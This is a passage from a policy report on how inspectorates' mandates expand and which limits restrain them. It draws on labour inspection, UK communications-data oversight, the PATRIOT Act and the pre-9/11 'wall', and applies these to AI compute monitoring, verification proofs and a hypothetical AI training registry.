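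About 150 countries have ratified the Convention, including Britain and France but not the United States. Many disputes over Article 3(2) concern immigration. In France, the labour inspectorate shares the work against undeclared employment with the police, the social welfare agency, and tax and customs officials (European Labour Authority, 2017). Finding undeclared staff is partly a labour inspector's job, because employers who hide workers from the authorities often cheat those workers too, but the same visit can expose a migrant worker to deportation.

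The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply the Convention, wrote in a 2006 survey that inspectors' primary duty is "to protect workers and not to enforce immigration law". It later asked France to ensure that nobody misused inspectors' right of entry for joint operations against illegal immigration. IALI, the international association of labour inspectorates, nevertheless expects its members to cooperate with police and immigration authorities, according to its *Roles of labour inspectorates in respect of migrant workers*.

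The Convention is weak partly because people disagree about what an inspector's job includes. Akandji-Kombé (2015), in *L'inspection du travail, l'entreprise et les droits des travailleurs* ("Labour inspection, the company and workers' rights"), found that after nearly 70 years it was still unsettled whether the job includes promoting employment. Newer ILO guidelines are stricter. Pintado Nunes (2024), in a slide from *ILO Guidelines on General Principles of Labour Inspection*, states that inspectors "should not be assigned subsidiary or additional tasks". But the Committee of Experts can only criticise a government, not fine or overrule it.

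Article 3(2) also limits duties rather than powers. It would probably not have stopped Britain from letting labour-abuse officers search people, because forced labour is within a labour inspector's field. The article's main drawback is that inspectors who avoid joint operations may miss traffickers the police could have helped them catch.

### Purpose limitation and firewalls

Britain's workplace-safety law uses purpose limitation, which restricts what officials may do with information. An information firewall stops the information from reaching another body at all. Aviation relies partly on a firewall between accident investigation and enforcement, and so did UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate for Iraq, when it accepted governments' intelligence but gave none back.

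The best-known purpose limit is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which bars organisations from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. This rule would do little to restrict how a register of AI chips is used, because it covers personal data, such as an engineer's name, but not a company's chip count. Governments can also restrict the rule for criminal investigations and taxation, and the regulation does not cover national security.

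Legislators can change a mandate's purpose. The EU opened Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2003 to work out which country should handle each claim. Since 2015, police have also been able to search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. The EU debated and passed that change, so it was not mandate creep in the full sense, but people who had already given fingerprints had no say in it.

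American census records had stronger legal protection until 1942, when Congress let other agencies see confidential answers under the Second War Powers Act. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found records showing that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry around Washington. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

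An existing exception can also weaken a legal limit. Since 1976, American law has kept tax returns confidential, with listed exceptions, including one for certain criminal investigations. In 2025 the tax service relied on that exception to give immigration officers about 47,000 addresses. A federal judge ruled against the practice that November, after the officers had received the addresses.

Firewalls cost money because each body needs its own staff and computers, and firms may have to report the same facts twice. They can also block useful warnings.

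### Independent approval of each request

In Britain, most requests for communications data need approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO received 226,383 applications in 2020 and 329,098 in 2024, while its outright rejections fell from 244 to 65.

Judges who work for the commissioner also refuse few applications for more intrusive powers. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* treats this as a sign of careful applications and rigorous judges, but refusals would probably also be low if the judges were too lenient. The thousands of requests for communications data that the office sends back each year are better evidence of scrutiny.

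The system has three weak points.

- **National security:** Intelligence agencies can approve their own requests for communications data on national security grounds. Public bodies reported 10,734 authorisations for that purpose in 2024, about 3% of the total.
- **Urgency:** Officials have increasingly marked requests as urgent, and IPCO has had to ask them to reserve that label for real operational needs.
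- **Access:** In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents. The commissioner challenged the decision and got them in September 2024.

The commissioner's own mandate has grown too. Since 2017 he has taken on several new tasks without extra money, including overseeing how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides what to do about software flaws. His budget for 2025–26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warns that further cuts could make inspections less thorough or slow down approvals, which would delay police investigations.

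Approving requests case by case also cannot show whether too many bodies have the power to make them. The office could handle every request well while the UK's list of bodies with access to communications data kept growing.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a power unless legislators vote to keep it, so the body that holds the power no longer keeps it by default. The three English ambulance trusts that never answered the Home Office would have lost their access to communications data if that access had had an expiry date.

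Legislators often renew powers that have expiry dates. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, with one short gap, until March 2020, when they lapsed because politicians could not agree on a new version. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was initially due to expire after six months. Parliament renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years, then passed a permanent law.

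But an expiry date can give critics leverage if they already have evidence. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under a PATRIOT Act provision due to expire in June 2015. Congress had to vote to keep the provision, and it banned the bulk collection. Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial lapsed in March 2005, three months after its highest court ruled against it.

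All of these cases concern terrorism, where voting against renewal is especially risky for politicians, so they don't show how often ordinary inspectorates' mandates are renewed. Expiry dates also take up legislators' time and encourage rushed deals. In November 2019, for example, Congress extended the last PATRIOT Act provisions for three months inside a spending bill.

### Published counts

Publishing the number of requests takes little effort and lets outsiders spot a trend, such as the doubling in British regulators' use of communications data, but it does not make anyone act on it. Parliament restored the Food Standards Agency's access to these data even though the agency had never reported using that access.

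Counts can also be wrong or incomplete. IPCO corrected its figures for 2022 and 2023 after finding possible double-counting, and it warns that public bodies classify their requests in different ways. It cannot publish whether intelligence agencies have used their power to hold datasets that include health records. A useful count would show who made each request, for what purpose, and how many people or companies it covered, because one request for a whole register can reveal more information than a thousand requests for single entries.

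### Collecting less

An inspectorate cannot hand over information it does not have. NASA destroys the original incident reports it receives. When the imaginary lift inspectorate still deleted its logs after 90 days, they were much less useful to detectives. But investigators may later need something the inspectorate has deleted.

Engineers hope to go further and let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the data behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips by how close each is to practical use. The table gives the ratings for five of them.

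| Check | What it can confirm | Readiness in 2026 | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Customers' identities and spending |
| Power meters | That a large group of chips is running | Usable now for rough detection | Little, but meters alone cannot tell AI training from climate modelling |
| Software location check | That a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term | Roughly where the owner keeps its chips |
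| Meter on the chip | How many calculations the chip has done | Needs research | Little, if it works as intended |
| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a declared model | Needs research | Little, if it works as intended |

The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, plus about four years to become widespread. Billing records are ready now, but they are also the kind of information that other agencies want.

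Cryptographers have made some progress with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a finished language model.

1. The auditor says what it will measure, such as how well the model refuses dangerous requests.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them.
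3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them.
4. The developer returns the score with a proof that the committed model produced it.

Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But the proof certifies the finished model, not the training run, so a compute monitor could not use it to determine how large the run was. Liang and colleagues say that proving the whole training process would take a prohibitive amount of computation. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a much smaller image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

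Other researchers are trying to design checks that work from outside the machine and reveal less. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that record a short fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have a protected facility check it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a single Nvidia chip to check what the chip is declared to be running. Its recordings include some in which training was hidden among work for customers. Ansari notes that existing methods can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but that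 nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to cheat.

An inspectorate could also have a language model read a developer's records inside protected hardware and release only a yes or no. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running models this way as "becoming operationally feasible", citing work by Microsoft and Anthropic. The protection is imperfect, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from one such system, Intel's SGX.

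All of these checks work best at sites that somebody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include cryptographic proofs of training. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors need sales records, informants or intelligence services to find those, and two of the proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. An inspectorate could therefore still need a great deal of information about everyone else, even if it learns very little about the companies that cooperate.

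### China's agent-identity system

China has built a system that splits sensitive information between two agencies. It links each AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, to a verified person or company without revealing that identity to the businesses the agent deals with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the researchers helped to build. It was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026.

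For individuals, the Ministry of Public Security records which person each reference number belongs to, and the State Information Center records which agents belong to that number. Neither has the other's records, so a legal authority trying to identify an agent's owner must get the number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry. A thief or a curious official with access to only one agency's records can't link an agent to a named person.

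He and his colleagues acknowledge that officials authorised to trace serious criminals might later trace people over minor offences or civil disputes. To make such creep "detectable and reversible", they propose an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics. None was in place when they wrote.

They also acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the state can compel both agencies. The barrier between the agencies is legal, and no technical control would block an improper order. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to see who was identified. An overseer who could combine them could also identify people, so stronger oversight would weaken the privacy that the split provides. The agencies do not notify people who have been traced.

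The split makes secret misuse by one agency harder, and two sets of records might expose a pattern of abuse. A cryptographic version that required several parties to unlock each identity would resist abuse better, as He and colleagues concede. But if the same government appointed all those parties, it could probably get them to agree.

### The wall before September 2001

Critics of firewalls often point to the "wall" between American intelligence officers and criminal investigators. It was meant to stop prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps, which were easier to authorise, to avoid the stricter rules for criminal ones. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for sharing intelligence with prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) found that officials "almost immediately misunderstood and misapplied" them.

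In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, was in the United States. A New York agent who worked on criminal cases asked to join the search. An analyst at headquarters said the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations prevented it, and he replied that "someday someone will die". Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

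The Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search. Defenders of firewalls can fairly say that the rules did not require this mistake, but a rule that officials misread can stop a warning as effectively as one that forbids sharing it. Officials also had reason to be cautious, because the court that approved wiretaps had barred one FBI agent from appearing before it after errors in dozens of applications. Other failures had nothing to do with the wall, such as the CIA's delay in putting al-Mihdhar on a watchlist.

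Congress relaxed the rules in October 2001. A year later an appeals court ruled that the original wiretap law had never required the wall.

Another reply is that a barrier between a safety registry and a tax office is unlikely to lead to deaths, because the two have little in common, whereas intelligence officers and criminal investigators were looking for the same terrorists. A firewall can also let urgent warnings through and block the rest. NASA, for example, passes on reports of hijackings. The rule for urgent warnings has to be short enough for a tired official to apply correctly. Someone also has to check how often officials use it, since British officials came to mark too many data requests as urgent.

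### Three requests to a training registry

Suppose a country sets up a registry of large AI training runs. Each entry lists the developer, the data centre, the start date, the approximate size of the run and the name of a contact. Officials may use the entries only for AI safety or, with an independent approver's consent, to investigate a serious crime. The registry publishes a count of all requests to use the entries each year, and its powers expire after five years.

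Suppose a tax office suspects that a developer has exaggerated its computing costs, and asks the AI oversight body for the size and date of every run. Purpose limitation blocks the request, because collecting tax is not an AI safety purpose and the office has not alleged a serious crime. The office can still demand invoices from the developer.

A detective wants to know whether a murder suspect, the contact for one run, was at the data centre on a particular night. Murder is serious enough for the approver to consider the request, but the registry has no door logs. If she asks for the suspect's contact details instead, the approver can ask why she can't get them from the employer.

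An intelligence service wants a monthly copy of the whole registry to estimate how quickly foreign companies are advancing. The approver refuses because the service has not named a crime or a safety problem and the law allows requests only for specific entries.

Suppose the law also says that nothing in it prevents disclosure for national security. The intelligence service then gets its monthly copy without asking the approver, and the registry leaves the transfer out of its published count because it is secret. Next, the service asks the registry to record the engineers' names and how many chips they use each day, so the registry now holds information it had been careful not to collect.

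The detective can then ask the intelligence service for the information she could not get from the registry. British law, for example, lets the domestic intelligence service MI5 share information to help detect serious crime. The tax office may get its figures the same way if it calls the case serious fraud. When the five years are up, ministers tell legislators that the registry is vital to national security but that they cannot explain why in public, and the legislators renew it.

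A narrower exception could require a judge to approve each disclosure, although in an emergency the approval could come a few days later. It could also bar the service from passing the information on or asking the registry to collect more, and require the registry to publish the number of disclosures after a delay. These rules would slow the service down and reveal a little about its interests. An agency could still break the rules in secret, as American technicians did when they hid antennas in UNSCOM's cameras, but officials could no longer lawfully undo every other limit with one sentence.

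### How strong is the evidence?

This ranking reflects how well experience supports each limit, which is not the same as how well it might work in an ideal design.

1. **Collecting less.** The argument is close to self-evident, and NASA has run its reporting system on this basis for 50 years. The limit lasts only while nobody orders the inspectorate to collect more.
2. **Independent approval.** British officials return thousands of requests a year, and the High Court kept the Shoreham pilot's statements from the police. Both show outsiders changing the result of real requests.
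3. **Purpose limitation and firewalls.** American census and tax records show that these can last for decades and then give way when a government badly wants the information.
4. **Expiry dates.** Legislators renewed most of the powers in the best-known cases, but sometimes narrowed one after a leak or a court ruling.
5. **Article 3(2).** It has given the ILO's experts grounds to object to immigration work, but they cannot make a government stop.
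6. **Published counts.** They help people to notice growth, but there is little sign that they restrain it by themselves.
7. **Cryptographic proofs and split custody.** Neither has a public record of keeping an inspectorate's mandate narrow. Proofs could move to the top of the list if they become practical, because they are a way of collecting less.
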